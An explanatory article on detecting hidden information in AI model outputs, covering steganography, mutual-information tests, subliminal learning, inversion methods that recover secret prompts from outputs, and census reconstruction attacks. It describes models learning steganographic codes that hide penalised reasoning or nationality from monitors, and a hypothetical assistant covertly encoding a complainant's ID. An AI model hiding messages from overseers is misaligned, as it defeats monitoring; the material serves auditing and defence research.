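# Reconstruction, mutual-information and round-trip tests for hidden information in model outputs

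## What it means for an output to carry more than it shows

An AI model's output can carry information that an ordinary reader does not get from it. A picture can hold a second picture in pixel noise too faint to see, and a paragraph can encode a number in its choice of words. Deliberately hiding a message in an ordinary-looking object so that an observer does not notice it is called steganography. *On the Limits of Steganography* (Anderson and Petitcolas, 1998) begins with Herodotus's account of how the Greeks learned of Xerxes' plans from a message under the wax of a writing tablet. The paper distinguishes steganography from cryptography, which conceals the content of a message but not its existence. Information can also end up in an AI model's output without anyone having meant to put it there.

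Suppose a company assistant writes a one-page summary of a staff complaint. In 16 places, either of two synonyms would serve equally well, such as "begin" or "start", or "large" or "big". The assistant always uses one word of each pair to stand for 0 and the other for 1, and its 16 choices spell out the employee number of the person who complained. A manager who reads the summary learns nothing about the number, but anyone who has the list of pairs and their values can read off all 16 bits.

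The source, S, is what an output may carry information about, in this case the employee number. The output, Z, is the exact text, including every word choice. The visible content, V(Z), is what a stated reader gets from the text's ordinary meaning. For the manager, it stays the same whichever synonyms the assistant picks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026) lists synonym choice among the known methods and gives limited capacity as a weakness, because only words with a valid substitute in context can carry hidden information. Sixteen bits is not much, but it is enough to identify one person out of 65,536.

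### Counting the bits

The count of 16 comes from information theory. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about the source before seeing the output:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of a value s, and the sum runs over all possible values. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty in one fair coin toss. (Natural logarithms give nats, each about 1.44 bits.) If all 65,536 employee numbers are equally likely, H(S) = log₂ 65,536 = 16 bits. If the company has only 1,000 staff and the numbers in use are common knowledge, H(S) is just under 10 bits. The summary then carries only that much information about the source, even though the code still takes up 16 places. So the number of places where a text could carry a bit is only an upper limit on how much information it carries.

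Mutual information is the amount by which the output lowers that uncertainty, on average:

I(S;Z) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

H(S|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing Z. In the example nothing remains for someone who knows how the assistant picks its words, so I(S;Z) = 16 − 0 = 16 bits. An equivalent formula compares how often a source and an output occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

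I(S;Z) = Σ p(s,z) log₂ [ p(s,z) / (p(s) p(z)) ]

The result is never negative, and it is zero exactly when S and Z are independent.

Mutual information measures how much an output reduces uncertainty about the source on average, so a particular output can still leave a reader less sure than before. For example, suppose the source is whether at least one of two fair coins came up heads, and the output shows the second coin. Before the reader sees the output, the answer is "yes" with probability 3/4, which gives an entropy of 0.81 bits. Heads settles the answer and reduces the entropy to zero. Tails makes "yes" and "no" equally likely, which raises the entropy to 1 bit. The two outputs are equally likely, so the average entropy afterwards is 0.5 bits and the mutual information is 0.31 bits.

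Mutual information is also a property of the process that produces outputs, not of any single output. Suppose a second assistant picks its synonyms by tossing a coin. One of its pages could be identical to a page from the first assistant, yet its word choices would carry zero bits about the employee. An auditor who has one page and knows nothing else about the assistant cannot tell which kind of assistant wrote it. The auditor needs many pairs of source and output, or needs to rerun the model with a different source and see what changes.

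Most real cases are noisier than this one. Suppose each of the 16 choices comes out wrong with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Each choice then carries 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits, where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The whole summary carries about 8.5 bits. This total falls to zero at an error rate of 50% and rises back to 16 bits at 100%, because a reader can then recover the message by flipping every choice.

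### The visible part and the hidden part

When the reader computes V(Z) from the output alone, the total splits in two:

I(S;Z) = I(S;V(Z)) + I(S;Z|V(Z))

The first term on the right is the information the visible content carries about the source. The last term is the hidden information, what the full text adds about the source for someone who already has the visible content. The identity follows from the chain rule for mutual information, I(S;Z,V) = I(S;V) + I(S;Z|V). Since V is a function of Z, it adds no information to Z, so I(S;Z,V) = I(S;Z).

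For the synonym summary, the split is 16 = 0 + 16. Both terms are non-zero if the summary also mentions the complainant's department. Suppose the company has 64 departments with 1,024 employee numbers each. Naming the department narrows 65,536 numbers to 1,024, which reveals 6 bits. That leaves only 10 hidden bits, because the code partly repeats what the text reveals.

How many of the 16 bits are visible depends on the reader. A manager who only wants to know what the complaint was about, and ignores the department, gets none of them, while a colleague with the list of synonym pairs gets all 16 from the same text. A claim that an output contains hidden information is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the reader. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence part of its definition,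 so a piece of model reasoning can be steganographic for one monitor but not for a more capable one. The definition builds on usable information, which is the information in an output that a specified class of readers can use. For example, a French text has no usable information for readers who know only English.

The condition that V(Z) comes from the output alone is easy to break. A manager who reads the summary next to an attendance sheet may work out who complained, partly from the sheet. The auditor then has to treat the sheet as known from the start and condition every term on it. A secret key can also hide information from an estimate of I(S;Z). If the assistant first scrambles the number with a random 16-bit key K that it uses only once, S and Z become independent, and a correct estimate of I(S;Z) is 0. For a reader who holds the key, I(S;Z|K) is still 16 bits.

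### What later processing can do

The data processing inequality puts a limit on every step after the output. If someone makes W from Z with no other access to the source, then

I(S;W) ≤ I(S;Z)

W can be a translation, a paraphrase, a classifier's verdict or a guess at the source. None of them can contain more information about the source than the output did, so a successful reconstruction is evidence that the output already contained the information. This argument fails if the reconstructor could learn about the source in another way. A reconstructor that has already seen the complaint file can name the employee without the summary, so the auditor also needs to know how well it does with no summary or with someone else's.

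The inequality does not cover how easy the information is to read. Printing the number that the 16 synonyms encode adds no bits, but it lets anyone read the number. An editor who swaps one synonym in ten at random reduces the information from 16 bits to the 8.5 calculated above, and no later editor can restore it without consulting the source.

A related result, Fano's inequality, uses the amount of information available to limit how often a guess can be right. With 65,536 equally likely numbers and 8.5 bits of information, no reconstructor can name the right number more than about 59% of the time. The bound is loose here, because even the best possible reconstructor is right only when all 16 choices came through intact, which happens about 19% of the time.

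### Leakage, trained codes and concealment

Sixteen hidden bits can get into a summary in quite different ways, and the formulas give the same answer for all of them.

Accidental leakage occurs when an output carries information that nobody wants there and that training doesn't reward including. For example, an assistant might echo the phrasing of a complaint, which differs from person to person. A well-known case in language models is subliminal learning. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a "teacher" model with some trait, such as a liking for owls, write datasets containing only number sequences. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to favour owls too. This happened only when the teacher and student shared the same base model, so the information an output carries also depends on which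 model reads it.

How widely the finding applies is less clear. According to a press summary from Nature Asia, the mechanism is unknown and the traits were simple. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect in open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download), but it was fragile. They trained their students with LoRA, which adds a small trainable component to a model without changing the original weights. In one set of runs, the share of answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the model had the same standing instructions in training and testing, but only to 12.9% when they removed those instructions at test time. When they trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. They could not check the OpenAI models in which Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect, because OpenAI does not disclose how its finetuning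 service works.

A trained code can arise without anyone designing it, when training rewards a model for using a piece of information and penalises it for showing that information. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) penalised particular words in a model's written reasoning, and the model learned to replace them with other strings that served the same purpose (*Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*).

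A model can also learn a code that others can read. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide each case from its own summary. In the training data, every English applicant was refused and every Welsh applicant was approved. The training penalised any explicit mention of nationality, and rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive one for Welsh applicants. The trained model decided about 90% of cases correctly, while comparing income with expenses gives only 70%. The original model, without this training, did just as well when it read the same summaries. The tone carried information about nationality despite the penalty, and any capable reader could use it, but an auditor who searched only for the names of nationalities would have missed it.

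Deliberate concealment requires a person or system that aims to hide something. Anderson and Petitcolas recount a story from the 1980s in which Margaret Thatcher, irritated by leaks of cabinet documents, apparently had the word processors encode their identity in the spacing between words, so that a leaked page could be traced to the disloyal minister.

An auditor cannot infer motive from a measurement of hidden bits alone. Other evidence is needed, such as what the training rewarded or whether the information goes to someone who benefits from it.

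### The prisoners' problem

The classic setting for deliberate concealment is the prisoners' problem, which Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories published in 1984. Two accomplices in widely separated cells need to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages through his agents on condition that he can read everything, and he hopes to deceive one of them with a forged message. The prisoners accept because they have to coordinate their plan. They must hide it in messages that look innocent to the warden and be able to tell each other's messages from his forgeries.

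According to Anderson and Petitcolas, the puzzle originated when the United States and the USSR wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities that would report, say, the number of missiles but not their location. Simmons used the prison story to interest academics in the problem while it was still secret. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the simplest form of the leak. The host country holds a key that decrypts each transmission, and it checks that nothing but the agreed message is inside. If two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same message, the sender's choice between them carries one bit, and the transmission passes the host's check either way. This is the synonym example with a single pair, where the ciphertext is Z, the decrypted message is V(Z), and I(S;Z|V(Z)) is 1 bit. Simmons found a much larger covert channel in two digital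 signature schemes of the time, as large as the open one.

Later cryptographers made the warden's task precise by defining a scheme as secure when the warden cannot tell its messages from innocent ones. The story only partly fits AI models. A model that writes out its reasoning and then answers from it is both sender and receiver, so there may be no second prisoner, and accidental leakage involves no prisoner at all. But wardens have long been able to change messages as well as read them. Anderson and Petitcolas mention a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?"

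Tests of model outputs use the same options. In a reconstruction test, the auditor trains a reconstructor on many past summaries and their employee numbers, then checks whether it can recover the number behind a new summary. A mutual-information test estimates I(S;Z), or the hidden term alone, in bits, and need not recover any particular source. In a round-trip test, the auditor turns a source into an output and back again, then compares the result with the original. If more detail comes back than the visible content could supply, the extra detail either came from something else in the output or was already available to the return step. In a rewording test, the auditor changes the words but keeps the meaning, as the censor did, and checks whether whoever relied on the output now does worse. Picking each of the 16 synonyms at random would reduce the hidden information in the complaint summary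 from 16 bits to zero, and the manager would still get the same report.

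## Recovering a prompt from what a language model returns

In a reconstruction test on a language model, the source is usually the prompt. Prompts are often secret. For example, a company may put standing instructions (a "system prompt") before whatever its customers type, and people who see only the answers may want to know them. Researchers call recovering a prompt from a model's outputs "language model inversion" and the reconstructor an "inverter". How well inversion works depends mostly on which output the inverter gets, because the model computes several things on the way to an answer.

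The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each of its layers, it computes a hidden state, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for every token. From the last layer's hidden state at the last token, it calculates a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Then it picks the next token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For any one new token, each step uses only the results of the step before. By the data processing inequality, the token can therefore carry no more information about the prompt than the probabilities do, and the probabilities can carry no more than the hidden states.

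### Hidden states and the injectivity theorem

Some operations inside a language model can turn different inputs into the same result, so many researchers assumed that hidden states lose part of the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that they almost never do. Their theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the usual design for language models, in which a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. With probability one,

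s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

for all prompts s and s′ up to the model's maximum length. Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and r(s; θ) is the last layer's hidden state at the last token of s. A function that never gives the same result for two different inputs is injective.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite maximum length, and model components that are all real-analytic, meaning that a power series can describe each one around every point. It also assumes that training starts from parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The "probability one" refers to the random choice of starting parameters.

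The proof starts with two different prompts and a measure of how far apart their hidden states are:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly when h(θ) = 0. Since all the components are real-analytic, so is h, and a real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. Finding one setting of the parameters that separates the two prompts rules out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, parameters that pass the last token's vector and position through unchanged separate them. If they first differ earlier, one attention head (a component that moves information between positions) can carry the differing token forward to the last position. Random starting parameters therefore produce a collision with probability zero. Because there are only finitely many pairs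 of prompts, this holds for all of them at once.

The probability of a collision remains zero after any finite number of gradient-descent steps. Each step is also a real-analytic map of the parameter space and, outside a set with no volume, cannot flatten a region into something with no volume.

The theorem doesn't rule out collisions built by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same vector, or collisions caused by rounding the parameters to fewer bits. It also allows two different states to be very close. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They set the threshold for a collision at a distance of 0.000001 and found none in any model they tested. The closest two states in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. Rounding the weights of several models to 4 or 8 bits produced no collisions either.

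If the map from prompts to outputs is injective, the output leaves no uncertainty about the prompt, so H(S|Z) = 0 and I(S;Z) = H(S). The last hidden state therefore contains all the information in the prompt, but a person looking at its list of numbers learns nothing. All of this information is hidden by the definition in the previous section, although nobody has concealed it. Since the theorem already establishes that hidden states contain the information, the open question is who can read it.

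### Reading the prompt back, token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues turned the theorem into an algorithm called SIPIT. It needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position of the prompt, all from one layer. It works from left to right:

1. At the first position, try a token from the vocabulary and compute the hidden state that it would produce.
2. If this matches the observed state, keep the token. If not, try another.
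3. Move to the next position and repeat, with the tokens found so far in front.

Since the earlier tokens are known, only one token at each position can match. Recovering a 20-token prompt from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens takes at most about a million tries, compared with roughly 10⁹⁴ for a search over whole prompts. In practice SIPIT needs far fewer, because it uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first.

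The method recovered all 100 test prompts exactly on GPT-2 Small, averaging 28 seconds per prompt. The prompts were 20 tokens long, and a tenth of them were random token sequences. A version that tried tokens in random order also succeeded but took over an hour per prompt. The method still finds the right token when the states are noisy, as long as the error in each state is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

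Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reran SIPIT on 100 ten-token prompts from web pages and again recovered every one. Their own variant is slower and reached 97.5% in its most thorough setting, but it lets an auditor tell whether a reconstruction is correct without seeing the original prompt. After choosing a token, it feeds the token back through the model and measures how far the result is from the observed state. By the end of the prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for successful ones.

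Recovery is much harder from the last hidden state alone. According to the theorem, this state identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient algorithm for that case to future work. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, froze several trained models and trained a second network to rebuild the input from the last token's state, using about a day of computing on one high-end GPU. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the network got 35% of the tokens right in 16-token texts and 5% in 512-token texts.

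Badger concludes that language models keep relatively little information about their inputs in these states. The theorem contradicts this if "information" means mutual information. The experiment measured how much information a decoder of this size and training could use, and that amount also depends on the text. For BERT, an older type of language model, the share of correct tokens at length 16 was 40% on general web pages and 72% on mathematical ones.

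### What choosing a token throws away

The theorem doesn't apply to the text that a model writes. Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* that "3-1" and "1+1" both produce the answer "2". The two prompts produce different hidden states and almost certainly different probabilities, but the difference disappears when the model picks its most likely token.

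A single output token from a vocabulary of 50,257 can carry at most log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits. A prompt of ten random tokens contains about 156 bits, so a one-token answer cannot identify it. Longer answers can carry more information, but they don't always do so. If a model refuses many different requests in the same words, even a long refusal reveals only that the prompt was one of those requests.

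Most deployed systems also choose tokens partly at random, so one prompt can lead to many answers. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) describe the relation between prompts and answers as many-to-many. Unless an answer contains enough detail to rule out all but one prompt, an inverter that works from text can at best find the most plausible prompt that would explain it.

### Recovering prompts from probabilities

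Probabilities lie between these two cases. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to recover prompts from them. It began with a small experiment that resembles the synonym code in the complaint summary. In each of 100 Wikipedia texts, the researchers replaced one word of the first sentence with a synonym and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The KL divergence, which gives most weight to the likeliest tokens, can fall to zero as the text after the swap gets longer. The researchers also stored the probabilities at 16-bit precision and counted the bits that the swap changed, and this count did not fall to zero. So a trace of the exact word remained, largely in the probabilities of tokens that the model would almost never pick.

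Morris and colleagues trained T5, a model that maps one sequence to another, to recover a prompt from the probabilities a language model assigns to the first token of its answer. They collected over two million prompts, ran each through Llama 2 7B and recorded these probabilities. They then split each list of 32,000 values into 42 pieces, which they fed to T5 as if they were words. T5 recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly for Llama 2 7B and 23% for its chat version. A model given only a sampled answer from the chat version recovered none exactly.

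That text-only inverter still reached a token F1 score of 65, compared with 76 for the one given probabilities. Token F1 combines the share of guessed tokens that appear in the prompt with the share of prompt tokens that appear in the guess. A guess can score well by getting the common words right, so exact matches are better evidence that the prompt was recovered.

#### Why the probabilities compress

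A list of probabilities for a whole vocabulary is large, and Morris and colleagues used only the list for the first token. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses the lists from many steps of the answer. Its method, PILS, relies on each list containing far fewer independent numbers than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

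Let V be the size of the vocabulary and D the length of the last hidden state h. The model computes its logits as Wh, where W is a fixed matrix with V rows and D columns. Every possible list of logits is therefore a linear combination of the same D columns, so it lies in a D-dimensional subspace even though it has V entries.

Turning logits into probabilities keeps this structure. On a logarithmic scale, the conversion subtracts the same constant from every logit, and the constant drops out when one compares two tokens:

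log pᵢ − log p_V = (wᵢ − w_V) · h

Here wᵢ is row i of W, and the last token in the vocabulary, V, is the reference. D such differences give D linear equations in D unknowns. If the equations are independent, they determine h, and h determines all V probabilities. D + 1 probabilities then contain as much information as the full list.

In a toy example, the vocabulary has four tokens and the hidden state is a single number h, with logits 0, h, 2h and 3h. The log probabilities of the first two tokens differ by h, so those two values determine the other two.

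An outsider usually doesn't know W, so they can't solve for h. But the differences are h multiplied by some fixed matrix, which an inverter can learn to use. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the compression reduces the number of values per step from 100,277 to about 4,600. Combined with the injectivity theorem, the argument also implies that exact next-token probabilities identify the prompt in principle, provided that multiplying by W loses no information about h.

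#### What more steps add

PILS compresses the probabilities at each step of the answer and feeds the resulting sequence to a T5 inverter. With one step, it recovered 24% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat exactly, about the same as the best version of the earlier method. This is consistent with the claim that the compression loses no information. With 16 steps, it recovered 40.5%. An inverter that Nazir and colleagues trained on 32 steps and tested on 64 recovered 51%.

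Inverters also improved when they used more steps at test time than in training. Nazir and colleagues report a gain of 5 to 27 percentage points from using 32 steps instead of 16, but the exact-match gains in their results vary even more. The exact-match rate rose from 23% to 57% for coding prompts to Llama 2 Chat, but only from 4.9% to 5.1% for conversational prompts to Llama 3 Instruct.

Later steps help partly because models tend to repeat the prompt. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, often repeat it word for word, while chat models paraphrase it. When Nazir and colleagues added steps one at a time, some prompt words became recoverable only once a related word appeared in the answer, such as "afraid" after "fear". Others became recoverable without such a link, such as "felt" when the model wrote "have". The gain therefore comes partly from visible content, but may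 also have another source.

PILS also did badly on models it had not been trained on. When Nazir and colleagues moved a PILS inverter from Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, its token F1 was 38, compared with 61 for a text-based inverter. They suspect that PILS learns features specific to one model's probabilities, while a text-based inverter has to learn more general ones.

### Searching for the prompt

An auditor who has the model's weights can also search for a prompt that reproduces the observed output. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, do this with an algorithm called SODA. It needs no example prompts to learn from. The auditor chooses a prompt length, and SODA starts with an even mixture of all tokens at each position. It then repeats these steps:

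1. Run the mixtures through the model and measure how far the resulting probabilities are from the observed ones.
2. Adjust each mixture in the direction that reduces the mismatch, and pull it slightly back towards an even mixture.
3. Replace each mixture with its leading token and run the model on that definite prompt. Stop if the output now matches.
4. From time to time, clear the optimiser's memory of earlier steps, and more rarely, start again from a random mixture.

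The details matter a lot. Without the pull towards an even mixture, the success rate fell from 79.5% to 20%.

SODA recovered 79.5% of 10,000 random sequences of one to ten tokens, using all the logits for one output token. The target was TinyStories-33M, a very small model trained on children's stories, and the next-best method recovered 19.7%. Natural text was easier, with 88% recovered for Reddit comments and 96% for children's stories. Length was the main obstacle. SODA recovered 14% of the random ten-token sequences from the small model and none from Qwen-2.5-3B, the largest model tested.

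With 100 restarts, SODA also recovered individual natural inputs of up to 17 tokens, but Skapars and colleagues give no success rate for that length. On 5,000 synthetic messages of 15 to 24 tokens that contained personal details, SODA recovered no message exactly but found 139 of the private tokens.

SODA's most useful property for an audit is that it produced no false positives when it had enough logits. In a test with prompts of up to three tokens, every prompt that matched the observed logits was the true one, as long as SODA had logits for at least two tokens at one step, or for the top token at two steps. When SODA had only the text of a one-token answer, 98% of the prompts it reported as matches were wrong. That fell to 49% with ten tokens of text and to zero with fifty. A prompt that reproduces a short answer is therefore very weak evidence of what the user typed.

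The same experiment gives the best-controlled comparison between levels of access, because the model, prompts and search stay the same. The table shows how many of the short random prompts Skapars and colleagues recovered exactly.

| What the search sees at each step of the answer | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Text and the top logit | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
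| Top 10 logits | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Top 100 logits | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 logits | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Seeing 100 logits for one output token helps recover the prompt far more than seeing 100 tokens of text. In the last row, the recovery rate falls from 99.9% to 94.1% when the output is longer, even though a longer output cannot carry less information about the prompt than its first token does. The extra output must have made the search harder, and SODA had only 1,000 steps. A recovery rate therefore measures what a particular method extracted, and the output may contain more information about the prompt.

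### Recovering prompts from text alone

Text-only inverters matter most in practice, since many services return only text. A common baseline, output2prompt (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024), trains T5 on pairs of answers and prompts. In tests by Nazir and colleagues, output2prompt exactly recovered 21% of prompts to Llama 2 Chat when the prompts resembled output2prompt's training data, but only 1.2% of prompts from a set of conversations that did not.

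Ye and colleagues reuse the target model as part of the inverter, so they need its weights. They train an encoder to convert an answer into vectors that the target model takes as input, and the target model then generates the prompt. They first train the encoder to produce similar vectors for different answers to the same prompt, then train it on pairs of answers and prompts. Averaged over eight datasets, the method recovered 10.4% of user prompts exactly, compared with 4.0% for output2prompt. It recovered 0.4% of system prompts exactly.

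Suhail and colleagues recover prompts without using the target model's weights. They ask the target model to continue from every token in its vocabulary, reverse the resulting texts, and train a new model from scratch on them to predict each previous token. They then fine-tune the new model on 400 real prompts with their answers. Given a new answer in reverse, it generates the prompt backwards. They report an exact-match score of 64.8% on 100 test prompts to Qwen3-0.6B, a small chat model, and 17% on answers from Llama 2 7B Chat.

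These two exact-match figures most likely include some credit for partial matches, rather than counting only prompts recovered in full. A perfectly recovered prompt has a token F1 of 100%, so the average F1 should be at least as high as the share of perfect recoveries. But the reported F1 scores, 63.6% and 12%, are lower than the exact-match figures. If partial matches do count, the figures aren't comparable with the rates above.

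The two research groups also disagree about which models are easier to invert. Suhail and colleagues got much better results on the chat version of Qwen than on the base version. Nazir and colleagues found base models easier, which they attributed to base models often repeating the prompt verbatim. The inverters, models and test prompts all differ between the studies, so either result could be specific to its setting.

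### Guessing, restating and hidden information

Recovering a prompt word for word does not show that the output contained hidden information, even if the inverter had no other access to the prompt. The inverter may have guessed much of the prompt from patterns common in prompts. Even if the information did come from the output, the answer may have simply restated the question.

Suppose the assistant from the previous section receives prompts of the form "Summarise this complaint from employee 40,213 in logistics". Its summary mentions logistics, and its choice of synonyms encodes the employee number. An inverter could write most of the prompt without seeing any summary, because all the prompts share the same wording, and it could get "logistics" from what the summary says. It would need to decode the synonyms only to recover the number, and getting the number wrong would barely lower a score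 that counts matching words.

Two further inverters can separate these contributions. The auditor trains the first on the same prompts, with the same architecture and the same amount of training, but replaces every output with a blank or with the output for some other prompt. Its success rate shows how much of the prompt can be recovered by guessing. The second receives only a paraphrase of each output, written by a model that has no access to the prompt, and its improvement over the first shows what the visible content adds. Anything more that the original inverter recovers must come from details that the paraphrase removed.

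The results are easiest to interpret in bits. Let L₀, L_V and L_Z be the average number of bits needed to encode the true source using an inverter that is given no output, a paraphrase of the output, and the full output. If each inverter is as good as possible and the paraphrase keeps exactly the visible content, then L₀ − L_V is the visible information and L_V − L_Z is the hidden information. For the employee number, L₀ is 16 bits, L_V is 10 because the paraphrase includes the department, and L_Z is 0 if the inverter has learned the code. This gives 6 visible bits and 10 hidden bits, as before.

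The comparison with a paraphrase can go wrong in several ways:

- If the auditor takes an inverter that learned from original outputs and tests it on paraphrases, it may fail just because the input looks unfamiliar. It has to train on paraphrases as well.
- A paraphrase that drops part of the meaning makes the hidden share look too large, and one that stays too close to the original wording makes it look too small.
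- Probabilities have no paraphrase. Their closest equivalent is an inverter that gets only the text, or a paraphrase of the text.

Even without newly trained inverters, there is strong evidence that output probabilities carry information about the prompt. SODA is a search method with no training prompts to imitate, and nobody could guess a sequence of random tokens. With ten output tokens, it recovered 98% of the short random prompts from full logits and 9% from text, so the logits carried a great deal of information about the prompt that the search could not get from the text. Skapars and colleagues also used SODA to find six triggers for unwanted behaviour that others had deliberately trained into a model. Two were meaningless strings of letters and digits, which an inverter that guesses typical prompts would be very unlikely to produce.

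Text-only inverters depend much more on familiar prompts. In another experiment, Skapars and colleagues trained one on children's stories and gave it 25 tokens of output. It recovered 29.4% of inputs from other children's stories, 9.9% of Reddit comments and 0.2% of random sequences. This drop could occur even if the inverter used the output, because natural text is more predictable than random tokens and takes fewer bits from the output to identify. But some of the 29.4% may be guesses made without using the output, since many children's stories begin with "Once upon a time". Measuring how many would require testing an inverter that receives no output.

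Suhail and colleagues try to avoid this problem by not pre-training their inverter on natural text, because it might then predict prompts from the dataset itself. This precaution is only partial, because text generated by the target model also reflects what people usually write, and the 400 fine-tuning prompts come from the same collection as the 100 test prompts. In their main results, they compare their inverter only with other inverters that are given the answer.

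GPT-4o gives a rough indication of how well an ordinary reader can recover a prompt from an answer. Ye and colleagues showed it four example answers with their prompts and asked it to guess the prompt behind a new answer. It got 4.3% exactly right, slightly more than the trained output2prompt. Their own inverter did better, but it also seems to rely on visible content. Its encoder raised the model's attention to words found in both the prompt and the answer from 1.46 to 1.70 times the average for the sequence.

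Ye and colleagues also ran two experiments close to a paraphrase-only comparison. In one, they replaced words in the answers with synonyms, and their inverter kept its lead over output2prompt. So the lead doesn't depend entirely on the exact wording, although both inverters had trained on unaltered answers. In the other, they had the target model paraphrase an answer several times and chose the paraphrase whose recovered prompt best explained the original answer. This raised exact recoveries from 6.65% to 7.05%, so the paraphrases evidently kept most of the information the inverter needed. But the original wording still influenced which paraphrase was chosen, so this experiment doesn't isolate the visible content either.

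The results for system prompts are consistent with this. The inverter recovered only 0.4% of the prompts exactly, but GPT-4o, standing in for a human judge, gave the reconstructions an average score of 94 for how well they matched the originals. The inverter recovered the instructions' meaning but rarely their exact words, as expected if it was drawing on the visible content of the answers.

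## Reconstructing records and training data from answers

A system's answers can carry information about the private records behind it as well as about the prompt. The source is then one or more of those records, and the output is everything the system publishes or replies. Several answers together can reveal a record even if no single answer does. In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone can rebuild most of a private database from its totals, given enough of them and sufficient accuracy.

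### Three people and two totals

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara work in one team, and a company wants to keep secret which of them have filed a complaint. Ana and Cara are women, and Ana and Ben work nights. The company publishes only two totals: one woman complained, and two night workers did. Let a, b and c be 1 for someone who complained and 0 for someone who didn't:

a + c = 1

a + b = 2

The second total is possible only if Ana and Ben both complained, and the first total then implies that Cara did not. Each total covers two people, but together they reveal all three secrets.

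If both totals had been 1, the list could have been either Ana alone or Ben and Cara. A total for the whole team would distinguish between them. If all eight combinations are equally likely beforehand, the first two totals provide 2.75 of the 3 bits on average, and the team total provides the remaining 0.25.

Inaccurate totals protect the team better. If readers know that each published total may be off by one, the totals of 1 and 2 rule out only the two combinations in which neither Ana nor Ben complained, leaving six of the eight.

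### How much error protects a database

Dinur and Nissim worked out how large the errors must be when there are many people and many questions. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the argument. The database has n people, each with one secret bit. The attacker knows everything else about them and asks how many people with some property have a secret bit of 1. Each answer may be wrong by up to αn.

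In the simplest attack, the attacker asks for the count in every possible group of people and then picks any list of secret bits that fits all the answers to within the permitted error, αn. For each group, the true count and the count from the attacker's list both lie within αn of the published answer, so they differ by at most 2αn. In the group of people whose bit is 1 but listed as 0, the two counts differ by the size of the group, so the group has at most 2αn people. The same is true of the people whose bit is 0 but listed as 1, so the list is wrong about at most 4αn people in total.

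With errors of up to 5%, the attacker therefore gets at least 80% of the secrets right. But this attack requires 2ⁿ questions, or about 10³⁰ for a hundred people. Dinur and Nissim also found an attack in which the number of random questions is only proportional to n. It uses linear programming, a standard and efficient technique, to find values between 0 and 1 that fit the answers, and then rounds them. This attack requires errors well below √n, so for 10,000 people the counts must be off by much less than 100.

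The 80% guarantee can be less impressive than it looks. If only 8% of people have a secret bit of 1, guessing 0 for everyone is right 92% of the time without using any answers. With errors of 5%, that guess could also fit every published count.

### The 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau tried to reconstruct individual records from its own 2010 census statistics. It had published more than 150 billion of these statistics, many for single census blocks, which can have as few as one resident. It kept the records themselves confidential, assuming that totals reveal much less. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) used 34 of the published tables to reconstruct the records.

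Small blocks are as easy to reconstruct as the example with Ana, Ben and Cara. For one block in South Dakota, the race table lists one White resident, the table of White residents by sex and age shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third table shows that he is non-Hispanic. For larger blocks, the researchers used integer programming, which searches for whole-number solutions to many equations at once, to find a list of people that would reproduce every table.

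They then compared the lists with the confidential responses of all 308.7 million people. Of the records, 46.6% matched on block, sex, race, ethnicity and exact age. The match rate rose to 91.9% when they put ages into 38 groups, the most detail the block tables give.

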